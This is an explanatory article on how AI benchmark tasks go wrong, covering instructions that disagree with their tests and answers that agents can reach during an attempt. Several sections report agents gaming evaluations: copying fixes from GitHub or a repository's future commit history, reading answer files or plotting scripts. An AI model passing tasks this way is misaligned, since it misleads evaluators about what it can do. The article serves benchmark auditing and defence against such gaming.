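# Detecting specification mismatches and answer leakage in AI benchmark tasks

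## What a benchmark task is made of and what makes it valid

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of marking attempts at them. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it passes. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), AI developers use coding benchmark scores to promote new models, and companies use them to decide which tools to buy. Many current benchmarks test agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and sometimes use the internet over many steps before handing in a result. Software has to mark this work, and it can be wrong in ways the score doesn't show. Its tests may require something that the task's description never mentions, so that good work fails. Or the answer may be in a file that the agent can open, so that the agent passes without doing the work.

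### One task and one attempt

A task has four parts. The instruction is the text that tells the agent what to do. The environment is the files, programs, and any network access the agent has while it works. The reference solution is the task author's own answer. The verifier is the set of tests or scripts, or in some benchmarks another language model, that decides whether an attempt passes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks in the same way for automated auditing, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the same four components for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks.

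An invented task has a one-sentence instruction: write the distinct email addresses in `contacts.txt` to `emails.txt`, one per line. The environment holds `contacts.txt`, which has seven lines but only three distinct addresses. Zoe's appears first, then Adam's, then Mia's. The author's reference solution is the command `sort -u`, which removes duplicate lines and sorts the rest alphabetically. The author ran it, saved the output, and wrote a test that compares `emails.txt` with the saved output line by line. A folder left over from this preparation is still in the environment and contains the saved output.

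Harbor, a framework for running agents on such tasks, gives each part of a task a fixed place on disk. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, the instruction is a text file, the environment is a folder that usually contains a recipe for building a container (an isolated miniature computer), and the solution and the tests each have their own folder. To begin an attempt, which Harbor's *Overview* calls a "trial", the harness (the program that manages the attempt) starts the container and passes the instruction to the agent. The agent works by issuing commands inside the container, and the harness keeps a transcript. When the agent has finished, the harness copies the tests folder into the container and runs the test script, which writes a number to a reward file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The benchmark score is the average of these numbers over all tasks.

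The score on the email task therefore depends on one comparison of two short files. An agent that lists Zoe, Adam and Mia in the order they appear gets 0.

### Validity as a match between two sets

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of a widely used coding benchmark, defines a task as valid when all solutions that satisfy its instruction pass and all others fail. A task is therefore invalid if its verifier rejects a solution that satisfies the instruction (a wrongful rejection) or accepts one that doesn't (a wrongful acceptance).

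The email task's instruction doesn't specify the order of the addresses. Three addresses can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so S has six members, but P has only one, and five of the six correct files fail. With ten addresses, only one of 3,628,800 correct files would pass. Agents don't choose an order at random, so the share of agents that fail needn't be five in six. An agent that uses `sort -u`, as the author did, passes without learning that order matters, while one that keeps the addresses in order of first appearance fails every time. The task therefore mostly measures which commands an agent habitually uses.

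Real tasks have the same defect. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 instructions by adding requirements that the tests enforced but the instructions didn't state. Most of the additions are short, such as an exact value, a string or an ordering. One of the tasks comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for vulnerable software. Two agent set-ups followed the instruction, used a directory's name as a fallback and reported `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample` because the reference solution strips the ending, which the instruction never mentioned. Tu and colleagues attribute such errors to what psychologists call solution fixation, in which task authors anchor on their own implementation and assume its implicit choices are obvious.

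A test wrongly accepts an answer when it checks too little. If the email task's test only counted the lines of `emails.txt`, any three lines of nonsense would pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case from the web framework Django, where a fix had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. In the paper's terms, an incorrect patch that passes is a false positive of the test suite, and a correct patch that fails is a false negative.

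Nobody can list every member of S for a real programming task, so benchmark builders check a few points. They commonly check that the reference solution passes and an empty answer fails, as Dan and colleagues confirmed for all 642 tasks in their release. This check is worth doing, but it would miss the flaw in the email task, because the author's sorted file passes, an empty file fails, and the other five orders are never tried. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models have to write verifiers, checks more thoroughly. It scores each verifier on the reference solution and valid variants of it, which should pass, and on ordinary errors and deliberate attacks, which should fail. Trying one valid variant in a different order would reveal the flaw in the email test.

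The notation makes S look more precise than it is. If `contacts.txt` held two spellings of an address that differed only in capital letters, competent readers could disagree about whether they were distinct, and so about which files belong in S. Dan and colleagues faced the same problem. Their audit of failed attempts flagged a task when the verifier had rejected a patch consistent with "a reasonable reading of the instruction", and it takes judgement to decide which readings are reasonable.

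### Why leakage needs a further condition

Suppose now that the agent finds the leftover folder and copies the saved output to `emails.txt`. The file has three distinct addresses, one per line, so it satisfies the instruction, and it also passes the test. Because the file is in both S and P, comparing the two sets doesn't reveal the shortcut. Loosening the test to accept all six orders would make S equal to P, but the agent could still copy the saved output.

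The problem is how the agent got the file, and a condition on finished solutions can't capture that. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) separate two conditions. Outcome validity, which is close to S = P, holds when the evaluation result matches success at the task. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the task targets. An agent that cannot remove duplicates from a list can still copy a file, so the leftover folder breaks task validity regardless of the test. Zhu and colleagues advise builders to isolate agents completely from the expected answers.

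Copying is one of several ways to break this condition. Zhu and colleagues give the example of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, some of which are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A trivial agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks without any knowledge of ticketing rules.

Unlike S = P, task validity also depends on what the task is meant to test. If the email task were meant to test how well agents search an unfamiliar file system, finding the folder would be the skill being tested and there would be no leak.

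Accidents like the leftover folder do happen. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* records that authors working in the older Terminal-Bench format sometimes copied the tests directory into the agent's container by mistake. Answers can also come from outside the container. On an earlier version of their benchmark, Dan and colleagues caught a frontier model copying reference solutions word for word from GitHub, the site that hosts the original code, on 351 tasks that it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of the 351. Some of that drop could be ordinary variation between runs, but it amounts to 114 tasks, about a third of the total. The model could solve the other 237 without copying, but nobody could have told from the original passes which tasks those were.

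### SWE-bench Verified, from release to retirement

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known benchmark with these problems. Its tasks come from the history of open-source software on GitHub, where users report bugs or request features as "issues" and programmers answer with "pull requests", which contain a code change and often new tests. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix and discarded every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the issue text is the instruction, the code before the fix is the environment, the human fix is the reference solution, and the project's tests are the verifier. An agent's patch passes if the tests for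 the fix now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do.

This procedure takes little effort and produces realistic tasks, but nobody wrote the four parts to fit one another. A maintainer writes tests to check a particular fix, often after a discussion that the agent never sees. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue described a setting that the program ignored. The test required a deprecation warning with an exact wording, which the maintainers had settled on while discussing the fix.

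OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an effort to screen out such tasks by hand. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to examine 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was, and on the extent to which the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or more on either question, or flagged another major problem. The developers faulted the issue text in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's best result rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Part of that rise could come from easier tasks, but OpenAI also saw higher scores among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

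Both rating questions concern wrongful rejection. The developers could report wrongful acceptance only in a free-text field, for example by mentioning tests that were easy to game, so it is not very surprising that the benchmark remained weak at preventing it. Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Language models helped write the new tests, so a few of these rejections may be wrongful, although the method loosens tests when they reject equivalent patches.

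OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified on February 23, 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited tasks.

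The 59.4% figure is a share of the 138 audited tasks, not of all 500, so it represents about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The true number is probably higher, since the other 362 tasks went unaudited. The rate among those should be well below 59.4%, at least for wrongful rejection, because o3 solved them reliably. An audit that starts from failures also tends to miss wrongful acceptance. Even 16.4% is a lot for a benchmark near its ceiling. If no agent could pass those 82 tasks by honest work, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

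OpenAI's other reason was contamination, the presence of tasks or their answers in a model's training data. This differs from leakage, where the answer is available during the attempt. OpenAI had GPT-5 probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized content over up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the task text for at least some tasks.

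Specification mismatches and answer leakage make each other worse. When a test contains a hidden requirement, the surest way to meet it is to have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1. Similarly, an agent that opens the leftover folder in the email task learns the one order that passes, while an honest agent can pass only by luck.

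OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation in July after its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Ganhotra notes that developers still report SWE-bench Verified scores, with footnotes about memorization. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

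### Recall and precision

The screening of 2024 was a method for detecting flawed tasks, and the later audits show that it missed some. Two measures describe how well any such method works. Recall is the share of real flaws that the method finds. Precision is the share of its findings that are real flaws. Suppose a reviewer goes through 100 tasks, 20 of which have one flaw each, and flags 25:

| | Flawed tasks | Sound tasks | Total |
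|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The reviewer caught 15 of the 20 flawed tasks, a recall of 75%, and 15 of the 25 flagged tasks were flawed, a precision of 60%. Either number alone is easy to inflate. A reviewer who flags all 100 tasks has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 20%. In 2024, OpenAI favored recall when it removed a task if any one of three developers flagged it, accepting that some sound tasks would be removed too.

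Precision also depends on how common flaws are. The reviewer in the table flags 75% of flawed tasks and 12.5% of sound ones, and its precision is 60%. If it flagged tasks at the same rates on a cleaner benchmark with 4 flawed tasks in 100, it would make 3 real findings and raise 12 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 20%.

The numbers of flawed and sound tasks in a real benchmark are unknown, unlike those in an invented table. Tu and colleagues measured recall on BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, against 24 flaws that experts had corrected independently. For another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, they used 12 flaws that their own auditing had found and the benchmark's creators had confirmed, so finding those 12 again is weaker evidence. They decline to call the share of findings that match a known list "precision", because a finding outside the list may be a false alarm or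 a real flaw that the experts missed.

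## Task descriptions that disagree with their tests

The solutions that satisfy a task's instruction can differ from those its verifier passes for four reasons. The tests may enforce a requirement that the instruction omits, contradict the instruction, or leave some of the requested behavior unchecked. The reference solution can also be wrong, and since task authors usually build their tests around it, the tests then reward the wrong answer.

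### Requirements missing from the instruction

When the instruction omits a requirement, P covers only part of S, and some correct solutions fail. In the vuls task, the instruction omitted the requirement to drop `.app` from the end of an application's name. Under the original instruction, agents had to keep names exactly as returned and trim only whitespace. Dan and colleagues added a rule to use the directory's name without `.app`. All five systems they then tested solved the task, which no earlier set-up had solved.

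They made the same comparison for 27 repaired instructions. Every earlier set-up had failed 18 of those tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 18. Some of the later systems were newer models, which may account for part of the gain, but a jump from no passes to all passes suggests that the added sentences account for most of it.

A missing requirement can concern either how the agent writes a solution or what the solution does. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) takes an example of each from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. In one task, the tests import a helper function, `get_annotation`, that the issue doesn't mention. A patch can do everything the issue asks and still fail because it lacks a function with that name. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the issue reports that `nthroot_mod`, which finds roots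 in modular arithmetic, misses the root zero. The reference patch and the tests also cover other issues that the description leaves out. OpenAI called the `get_annotation` test "narrow" and the SymPy tests "wide". Adding a sentence or two about the other issues would fix the SymPy task, but telling the agent to write `get_annotation` would dictate how the patch works internally.

### Contradictions

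An agent can sometimes guess an unstated requirement, but if the tests contradict the instruction, it has to disobey the instruction to pass. OpenAI found such a task in SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent has to turn table-of-contents entries into lines of Markdown, a simple text format. The instruction prescribes the exact spacing, and its examples have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. An agent that copies the examples fails, so S and P have no member in common.

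Tu and colleagues found two contradictions in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed both. One task requires a list of drugs written as SMILES strings, which represent a molecule's structure as text (ethanol is `CCO`). The evaluation script checks for ordinary names such as "Foscarnet", so a list in the requested format fails. The other task's instruction is to analyze `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. The file names suggest recordings at different sampling rates, so the two analyses would probably give different numbers. The proposed fix is to name the file that the task supplies.

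Annotators and nine subject-matter experts had reviewed ScienceAgentBench over several rounds without catching either error. Reviewers could miss these errors because each file makes sense by itself, and the conflict appears only when someone compares the instruction with the script or the reference solution.

A contradiction between an instruction and its test doesn't show which one is wrong. The SMILES task could be fixed either by changing the script to accept SMILES strings or by changing the instruction to ask for names. Dan and colleagues corrected instructions that were wrong, but they discarded tasks whose tests were wrong because they refused to edit a test to suit an instruction. In one discarded task, from a collection of web applications called webclients, the instruction declared a function that takes an `Element`, a single part of a web page, but the test passed it a `Document`,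 the whole page.

### Requested behavior that the tests leave unchecked

If the tests check too little, P contains solutions that are not in S, and scores are too high. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent has to add a cache to flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The cache stores results so that the program needn't fetch them again. Dan and colleagues found that the tests covered only cases in which the cache meets an error. An agent could therefore get full marks with a `setJSON` function that stores nothing and a `getJSON` function that always returns false.

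The gap between a task's description and its tests is often smaller than this. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* describes a patch whose tests checked only the default ordering of a set of records. The patch passed but introduced a fault that appears when a query sets its ordering explicitly.

To find such a gap, a reviewer has to notice a missing check. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, has the auditor break the instruction into testable requirements, typically 15 to 60 per task, and record whether the verifier covers each one. For the flipt task, the auditor would list a requirement to return stored values and record that no test covers it.

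### Wrong reference answers

The reference solution to one BIXBench question counted FAM138A as a protein-coding gene. Tu and colleagues list this as a factual error because FAM138A produces RNA that cells do not translate into protein. When a question has a single right answer and the verifier accepts only a different one, the right answer is only in S and the accepted answer is only in P, as in a contradiction. A reviewer can catch the contradiction between one space and two by comparing the files carefully, but has to know or look up the biology of FAM138A to see that the reference is wrong.

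The usual check that the reference solution passes the tests doesn't catch these mismatches, since a wrong reference passes its own tests. Auditors therefore need a rule for which part of the task takes precedence. *TestJack* gives precedence to the instruction and treats the reference solution as a convenient guide to correct behavior that never overrides it. Some wrong answers are easier to prove wrong because they also conflict with written rules. *VerifierBench* excludes five tasks from a benchmark of function calls because their answer keys broke the rules for default arguments.

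### How common each flaw is

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or 66%. Mismatches between instruction and tests account for 190 of the 480:

| Flaw | Repaired | Removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | 119 | 22 | 141 |
| Contradiction | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Insufficient tests | 1 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 130 | 60 | 190 |

Another 247 tasks had faults in the grading scripts or the container, and the remaining 43 leaked part of the solution or fitted no category. A mismatch between description and tests was therefore the main flaw in about 26% of the original benchmark's tasks.

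Unstated requirements outnumber insufficient tests by four to one, but this ratio is unreliable. The table counts each task once, under the flaw that its main edit addressed, so it omits any second flaw in the same task. Of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements, 94 came from a final pass over the whole benchmark rather than from a flag that engineers had confirmed, and some of the added sentences may state things that most agents would have guessed. The table probably undercounts insufficient tests. In OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, human reviewers saw only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, yet they chose low test coverage as the most common problem in about 69 of them, or 9.4% of all 731 tasks. The table has no row for wrong references because Dan's team changed none.

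*CodeAssay* (2026), a code-writing benchmark, reports a different mix of flaws from an audit of 138 of its own tasks. The tests were weak in 59 tasks and required unstated behavior in 28, and in seven the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. In total, 87 tasks had at least one flaw, and some had more than one. The auditor wrote incorrect solutions to see whether the tests would reject them, which may explain why this audit found so many weak tests. After the repairs, average correctness rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, but among models given the standard prompt, the gap between best and worst grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. Wrongful passes and wrongful failures can roughly cancel in an average but still distort the comparison between models.

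### BenchGuard's categories and the authors' blind spot

BenchGuard, the auditing tool that Tu and colleagues built, sorts flaws by the part of the task at fault. It has four categories and 14 subcategories:

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | wrong logic; wrong data handling; wrong output format |
| Evaluation | judge tied to one approach; check that differs from the specification; valid output formats not handled; wrong numerical tolerance; randomness not handled |
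| Instruction | essential information missing; contradiction; impossible task |
| Environment | missing or conflicting software; wrong file paths; too few resources |

No subcategory is specific to tests that check too little, so the flipt cache would fall under the general category for checks that differ from the specification. The choice of category is also often debatable. If a flaw could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, BenchGuard's prompt tells the model to attribute it to the instruction, on the grounds that reference programs usually come from working code while authors leave their assumptions out of the text. This preference may partly explain why Tu and his co-authors class 21 of the 24 flaws that experts corrected in BIXBench as incomplete instructions.

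They attribute these omissions to solution fixation and the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining not knowing something. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, similarly argue that domain experts are the least likely to spell out their assumptions. Both papers infer this from the errors, not from studying how people write tasks. The explanation fits benchmarks with purpose-written tasks better than SWE-bench, where the person who reported a bug often had no part in writing the fix or its tests.

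Some omissions in task descriptions are deliberate. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) reports from experience as a Terminal-Bench reviewer that many task authors start with an instruction that works and delete words until the models fail.

### Fair difficulty and underspecification

Deleting words from a task description lowers the pass rate, but the task then measures whether an agent can guess what the author removed. Bercovich wants difficulty to come from the problem itself, not from a missing fact. *Relic* (2026) allows hidden test cases but not hidden requirements. If the instructions require a program to read all valid files in JSON, a common data format, the tests may use a JSON file that the agent has never seen. If the instructions require JSON and CSV support, the tests may not also require YAML, a third format. Likewise, if the instructions require an error log, the tests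 may not require exact wording that the instructions don't give.

The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro for Dan and colleagues applied a single criterion: the instruction must state every behavior that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it. Without the limit on implementation details, engineers could fix every unstated requirement by pasting the reference solution into the instruction. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the reference was written, because stating what those tests required would have given the solution away.

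Behavior and implementation can be hard to separate. A function's name is an internal detail if only the patch uses it, but it is part of the behavior if other programs have to call it. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes a task about Linux file permissions with two sets of tests. One set checked that the right people could perform the right operations, and the other inspected the permission settings directly. The second set could reject a correct solution that achieved the same result with different settings.

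Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* offers a check for ambiguity: two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. For example, a task fails this check if its description doesn't specify where to save a script but its tests look in only one place. Bercovich sets a stricter standard. If two experts each write a verifier from the instruction, any solution that passes one verifier should also pass the other. The email task fails this standard if one expert's verifier compares the files line by line and the other's ignores order.

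A low pass rate alone doesn't show whether a task is broken or just hard. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails all of many trials, the task is usually broken. Yet *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) classes 575 of its benchmark's 4,404 task specifications as "hard but fair", meaning that no agent solved them blind but three reviewing models agreed that the text gave a competent engineer everything needed. The reviewers could see the hidden tests, and a requirement can look obvious to someone who has just read the test for it, so 575 may be too high.

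### Requirements that a competent reader could infer

No instruction can state every requirement, and some unstated requirements are clearly fair. Bercovich recalls a language model that labeled an instruction insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three meters tall. In harder cases, fairness depends on how much a competent reader can work out.

In a programming task, developers can infer some requirements from the surrounding code. If every other function in a file raises the same type of error for bad input, a test can fairly require a new function to do so too. OpenAI counts a missing requirement as a flaw only if it is "not reasonably inferable", and gave its investigating agents the code repository so that they could check. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) ask whether every correct fix that competent developers might reasonably write would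 pass the tests. These developers work in the repository and have read the instruction, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. To answer the question, a language model lists what the tests require and marks each requirement as settled by the specification, settled by convention or existing code, or open.

Existing code can also suggest a different behavior from the one the test requires. In one Django issue, a date-selection menu crashes when it receives an enormous year, month or day. The test requires the repaired code to return `0-0-0`, a value that appears nowhere in the issue. For other invalid dates, the menu already returns the values the user submitted, so a developer who followed that precedent would fix the crash but fail the test. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* reports that none of fifteen attempts passed. Aggarwal and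 Hu's model receives only the instruction and the tests, not the repository, and they acknowledge that it can therefore misjudge details that a developer could settle by reading the existing code.

The models flagged four tasks that human annotators had cleared and nearly all the leading agents passed. These tasks are flawed by the definition of S and P, which covers every reasonable fix and not only the most likely one. One task, for example, required a fixed order for a list without duplicates, so a correct list in another order would fail. If agents nearly always choose the expected order, the flaw hardly affects their scores. Whether to call it a defect depends on whether the benchmark has to be fair to every possible solution or only to the ones agents submit.

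Scientific conventions are harder to check than code because they aren't in the task's files. One BIXBench task asks for genes whose activity differs between patients and a control group. The reference solution also adjusts for sex, which changes the result, but the instruction doesn't mention this adjustment. A biologist might call it standard practice, but the experts who revised the benchmark decided to state it. In another task, the reference solution drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, and the instruction doesn't mention excluding them. All five models that Tu and colleagues used flagged this, though the experts had not. There may have been a good reason to exclude those samples, but an agent couldn't infer from any general convention which two to drop.

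Wang and colleagues allow for such cases by distinguishing major issues, which make a task unsolvable, from minor ones, which can be overcome with enough domain expertise. Their tool audited 34,285 tasks, and in 15.1% of them the worst problem it found was a minor issue. Bercovich reports that reviewers and task authors often reach a stalemate over such tasks, with the reviewer calling a task underspecified and the author replying that the detail is standard in the field. The proposed remedy is to make the author cite an authoritative source. Reviewers can also add the disputed detail to the instruction and run the task again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing one fact that the agent didn't know, and Bercovich considers it weak whether or not the fact is standard. This seems a little too strict for a benchmark of professional knowledge, where knowing the standard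 method may be part of the skill.

A format rule can create a mismatch even when someone adds it to prevent one. A BIXBench question asked for the difference between the median "treeness" (a statistic of evolutionary trees) of fungi and of animals. The experts added an instruction to report it as a decimal proportion, not a percentage. But the language model that marks the answers accepts both, and Tu and colleagues consider the addition arguably unnecessary. Before the revision, S and P both contained the right value in either form. Afterwards, S contained only the decimal while P still contained both, so the verifier now accepts an answer that breaks the instruction. This is a mismatch by definition, but it is harmless in practice because an agent that reports the right percentage has still done the biology correctly.

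## Answers the agent can reach without solving the task

Even a carefully worded task with fair tests is compromised if the agent can look up the answer. A piece of information is a leak when it meets all three of these conditions: the agent can reach it during the attempt, it settles the answer and leaves little work to do, and using it bypasses the skill the task targets.

In the email task, the folder with the saved output meets all three conditions for a leak. A note warning of duplicate addresses would be within the agent's reach, but it wouldn't determine the answer, because the agent would still have to remove the duplicates. `contacts.txt` determines the answer, but turning it into a clean list is the skill the task is meant to test.

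*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) defines "ground truth access" as unintended information that lets a model pass without completing the intended task. *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "solution contamination" and adds the requirement that the information go beyond what an agent would have in the setting the evaluation imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug can't look up a fix that someone else will write next month. According to CAISI's *Background* to the same work, the evaluator's intent determines what counts as cheating, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

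A leak can exist even if no agent has used it, so Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, record whether a leak exists separately from whether an agent used it. They examined nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. Agents had an open route to outside answers in seven set-ups and a partly open one in the other two, but the evidence didn't establish that an agent had retrieved an answer in any of the nine. In all four incidents they confirmed, the harness itself exposed benchmark material.

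### The instruction itself

In a SWE-Bench Pro task from the email service Tutanota, the agent was instructed to change the try-catch block (code that handles errors) around the call to `aes256Decrypt` in the function `decrypt`. Dan and colleagues rewrote the instruction to describe only behavior, so the agent now has to find the right place itself. Under the new instruction, when the encryption library raises an error, the application must raise its own `CryptoError`, which the code for stored credentials then converts to a more specific error.

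Dan's team had a language model compare each task's instructions with the tests and the reference patch to find instructions that leaked the answer. Very long lists of requirements were a warning sign, because they often transcribed the patch. Other instructions contained expected values copied from the tests. Engineers rejected many of the leakage flags, but they repaired 18 tasks and discarded four, together about 3% of the 731. This count understates how much of the benchmark was exposed, because it leaves out leaks through version history and the network, which the team closed for every task at once.

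Removing a leak from an instruction can conflict with stating what the tests require. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark where models have to prove their fixes correct, gives each model a specification that should match the hidden tests but reveal nothing about the fix beyond what the public bug report discloses. One report concerns the thresholds that a program returns for a receiver operating characteristic, a curve used to judge classifiers. The report proposes capping the thresholds at one, but the real fix puts infinity at the front of the list, and the hidden test requires it. A correct specification therefore has to mention infinity, which discloses part of the fix. *SWE-Proof* accepts such disclosures in a minority of tasks. That seems right, because no agent could have worked out the infinity from a report that proposed the opposite remedy, so stating it doesn't let the agent skip any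 work the task could have tested.

Some SWE-bench bug reports contain the solution. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined the patches from SWE-Agent with GPT-4 that had passed the tests. For 32.67% of these patches, the solution was already in the bug report or the comments below it. Another 31.08% passed because the tests were weak. Removing the suspect passes cut the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

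The 32.67% figure probably overstates leakage through the instruction, because it includes solutions that appeared only in comments. SWE-bench gives the agent the text of the report but not later comments, which the agent would have had to find online. The figure is also a share of passes rather than all tasks, and tasks that give away their solution are presumably easier to pass. When three members of the team read every report in SWE-bench Verified, they found solutions in the report or discussion for 37 of the 500 tasks, or 7.4%.

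A harness can leak an answer to the agent even when the task's instruction is sound. Some agents receive worked examples in their prompt. Mohl and colleagues write that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team found a bug that leaked benchmark data through one such agent on τ-bench. An auditor who read only the task's files would miss this leak.

### Files in the environment

WebArena tests whether agents can navigate websites, for example to find a shop's best-selling product of the year. A configuration file on the same file system as the agent listed the reference answers to its 812 tasks in plain text. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes this as "answers shipped with the test". The paper's auditing system, BenchJack, found the exposed answers by examining the benchmark, then confirmed that an agent could use them to score without doing the tasks.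 The audit shows that an agent could access the answers, but not that any model on the leaderboard had read them.

A similar leak occurred in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to recover a secret string called a flag. A configuration file in the environment accidentally contained one of the flags, and CAISI learned of this only after agents had read it.

Sometimes a file that reveals the answer belongs in the environment. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research by running its code. One task tells the agent to run three scripts, which process images, train a model and plot the results, and then report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the plot. The plotting script contains those labels, and GPT-5.4 read them there without running any of the scripts. A language model that scanned the transcript flagged this, and a human reviewer gave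 it the highest severity grade. Mohl and colleagues found that CORE-Bench tasks frequently exposed answers in plotting code or results files.

WebArena's maintainers can move the answer file out of the agent's reach, but deleting the plotting script would make the CORE-Bench task impossible. A better fix for that task would be to ask for something that exists only after the scripts have run, such as a measured value from the trained model.

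### Version history

Software projects usually keep their history in Git, a program that records every change as a "commit". If the person who builds a SWE-bench environment copies the whole history, the copy also includes the later commits, among them the fix.

IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Researchers then found that in 24.4% of its attempts the model had searched the commit history to copy the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues instead give the share as about a quarter of the model's correct answers. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developers had used outdated container images that still held future commits. They reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

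Other evaluators encountered the same leak. Mohl and colleagues found transcripts in which models read the later history of a SWE-bench Verified project and implemented the human fix word for word. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories.

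Evaluators close this route in different ways. Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the bug report but keeps the older commits, which a real programmer would also have and might use to work out how a bug arose. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a stricter method at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and its own coding model. Cursor's harness replaces the history with a single commit and restores the original only for scoring. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bars agents from inspecting history at all. Where it can't disable the relevant commands, it counts a successful attempt as a failure if the transcript contains them. That rule is easy to enforce, but it also penalizes an agent that looked only at old commits and learned nothing about the fix.

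### The open network

An agent that can't find the fix in its container may look for it elsewhere. Poolside, which develops coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that after it cleaned up the local copy of a project, its agent searched GitHub for the project and its fix. Blocking GitHub was harder than Poolside had expected.

The frontier model that copied 351 SWE-Bench Pro solutions also took them from GitHub. Dan and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 5 on their repaired benchmark with network access. The model contacted sites that host code in 32 of 642 attempts, and in 25 it downloaded the task's own project.

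Jain reports a much higher rate for an earlier model. An auditing model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro without being told which attempts had passed. In 57% of them, the agent had found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the local history. Differences in prompts may explain part of the gap from Opus 5, since Jain notes that attempts to find the answer became more common when the model was prompted to work without stopping.

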